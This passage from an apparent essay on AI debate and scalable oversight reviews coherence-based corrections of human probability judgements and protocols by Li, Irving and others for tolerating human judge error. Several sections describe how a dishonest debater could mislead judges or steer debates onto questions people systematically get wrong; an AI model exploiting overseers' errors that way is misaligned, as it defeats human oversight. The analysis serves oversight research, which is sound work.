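| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person separately reduced the error by 9 to 19%. Correcting the whole group together gave an error 3 to 14% lower than simple averaging. The theorem already showed that correction couldn't increase the error, so the experiment shows only how much correction helped.

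A second measure, which has no such guarantee, is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that did not. It also improved in all five groups when the researchers corrected each person's forecasts. On the first measure, however, even the corrected individual forecasts of share prices scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to everything.

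Finding the nearest consistent set of ratings becomes impractical when there are many related claims. Predd and colleagues sped it up by repeatedly correcting groups of up to three ratings. Their method took about ten seconds for 1,598 different events, while an earlier method took hours.

### Giving consistent judges more weight

When several judges rate the same claim, the average can favour those who contradict themselves less. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people extra questions related to the main one. They adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average.

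Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these experiments, in which 58 students answered questions on 60 topics. For example, students rated the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two ratings should add up to the third. If someone answers 70%, 40% and 80%, each answer has to move by 10 points. One of the formulas that Collins and colleagues tested is

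weight = e^(−10 × distance)

where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is 0.17, so this person gets a weight of 0.18, while someone who needs no correction gets 1.

With the best settings, weighting reduced the average error on these questions by 21.4%. It reduced the error by 38.0% in another set of experiments, where 2,858 people had to combine stated probabilities. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also found a benefit in nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election.

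Giving more weight to the answers of consistent people can work on factual questions because people who know the answer are consistent without trying. It worked better when the questions on a topic were far apart than when people answered them one after another. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who see related questions together can make their answers consistent without knowing the facts. A debate judge would usually see a claim and its parts together, which is the arrangement where weighting worked less well.

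Consistent people can also be wrong. In the experiments with stated probabilities, four participants answered 50% to everything, which happened to be consistent. When the formula strongly favoured consistency, adding more people eventually made the average slightly worse, partly because large groups were more likely to include one of these four.

Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon is just as consistent as someone who is certain that Armstrong was. This is a serious weakness for debate, because a skilled dishonest debater would try to convince the judge of the false conclusion and every step towards it. If he convinced only some of the judges, weighting judges by consistency could give those judges the most influence. Choosing judges by their consistency on other subjects might not help much either, because such consistency was only a weak guide to accuracy on factual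 questions.

### Checking a few parts at random

Li and colleagues replace the estimator's probabilities with yes-or-no answers. Alice answers every subclaim, and she loses at once if those answers don't imply her answer to the main claim. Bob can then either object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes the false answer at least a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, Bob wins by pointing out that one mistake would reverse the result.

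This forces Alice's answers to be consistent, but the proof treats human answers as correct by definition. If people can be wrong, repeated debates become risky for an honest debater. If the chance of exposing a false answer is one in four at each of three levels, a single debate may catch a false claim only 1 time in 64. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 190 debates. If people independently misjudge 1% of the final subclaims, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of them.

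*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses the same trade-off for a person questioning a single AI. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Several small checks can still be better than one large check if they are much easier for people. In an example with assumed levels of difficulty, five random checks of a matrix calculation met the error targets, while redoing the calculation with the same total effort did not. The guarantees require known limits on human error, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure human error because their simulations used only language models.

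*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents single-AI protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of human answers are wrong. It suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Rephrasing might also reduce unpacking effects if some versions list specific cases and others don't. But neither method removes a bias that affects every person and every version.

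It is also unclear how many real questions are robust enough. An experiment in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) used 50 images selected because they met its robustness requirement, so it can't show how common robust questions are.

### Letting one debater overrule people

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (UK AISI, 2025) assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explores a weaker assumption that allows people to be wrong about a small share ε of questions, even if nobody knows which ones and everyone makes the same mistakes.

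Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that may reject at most a share ε of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If people are wrong about no more than ε of the questions, Bob can replace exactly those wrong answers with the right ones, so Alice can't win with a false claim by exploiting human error. But Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones, so Alice needs an argument that would survive wrong answers to any ε of the questions. Irving describes this result for debaters with unlimited computing power, and is less confident that it holds when their computing power is limited.

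For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can reject 100. If Alice argues that 700 out of 1,000 studies support a treatment, she still has a majority after he reverses 100 of them. If her argument needs all of its 30 steps, he can win by reversing one. The protocol therefore protects against false checklists only because it makes every checklist impossible to defend, including true ones.

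Bob can't list his decision about every possible question in advance. Irving's solution adapts Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination technique, which saves a copy of a debater for the opponent to question later. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob sees the main question. Cliff decides whether to reject each question and returns to his saved state after every answer. Testing him on a random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff may need to work out a great deal before the debate starts. Irving considers building him up gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to do this when different branches lead to the same question.

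### A share of which questions?

A limit of 1% means little until someone specifies which questions count. Irving considers both the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters put to them, and these could be very different. Suppose people are wrong only about a strangely worded 1% of ordinary questions, and debaters learn to end every debate on one of them. People are then wrong about 100% of the questions in debates.

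If the limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can reject all the strange ones. If it applies to the questions in debates, he can reject only one in a hundred of them, and the assumption about human error is false. Developers can observe the questions debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

Counting ordinary questions could make the protocol useless to honest debaters. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai imagines a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop, with errors counted over all possible programs. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can reject them all. The same could happen in a debate about a software change, since far fewer than 1% of the questions people normally receive concern any one change. Irving's reply does not address this.

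Dai also asks how anyone could determine ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replies that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately. If developers know the distribution of questions, which he considers hard, they could learn something about ε by comparing the teams' answers with the judges'. However, a team that shared the judges' biases would miss the errors those biases cause.

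Irving also suggests raising ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it slightly. He admits this option "isn't amazing". This method shows how much human error the protocol can allow for while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

A single value of ε may not be enough. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, points out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction.

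### What inconsistency reveals about the error rate

Consistency checks partly answer Dai's objection, because they can show that an assumed ε is too low even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose judges answer 200 sets of three yes-or-no questions: is A true, is B true, and are both true? The answers conflict in 30 sets, for example because a judge says yes to A and to B but no to both. Each of those 30 sets contains at least one wrong answer. If no question appears in more than one set, at least 30 of the 600 answers are wrong, or 5%, which rules out an ε of 1% for these questions. If sets shared questions, one wrong answer could cause several conflicts and the minimum would be lower.

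The same checks can't provide an upper limit on a judge's errors, because a judge who says yes to all 600 questions never contradicts herself but could be wrong every time.

Probabilities work the same way. The truth is a consistent set of probabilities, all 0s and 1s, so a judge's ratings can't be closer to the truth than they are to the nearest consistent set. For the physicians' four ratings, the squared distance to that set is 0.10, so their total squared error is at least 0.10 whatever happens to the patient. It would be 1.59 if he died in hospital. For the judge with the 21-point gap, the minimum is only 0.007.

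To test a value of ε for Irving's protocol, experimenters would also need to draw their questions from the distribution that limits Bob's rejections. A consistency check adds related questions to each one it tests, and the wrong answer might be to one of the added questions. An error rate of 5% across all 600 answers would therefore not prove that people are wrong about 5% of the questions drawn from that distribution.
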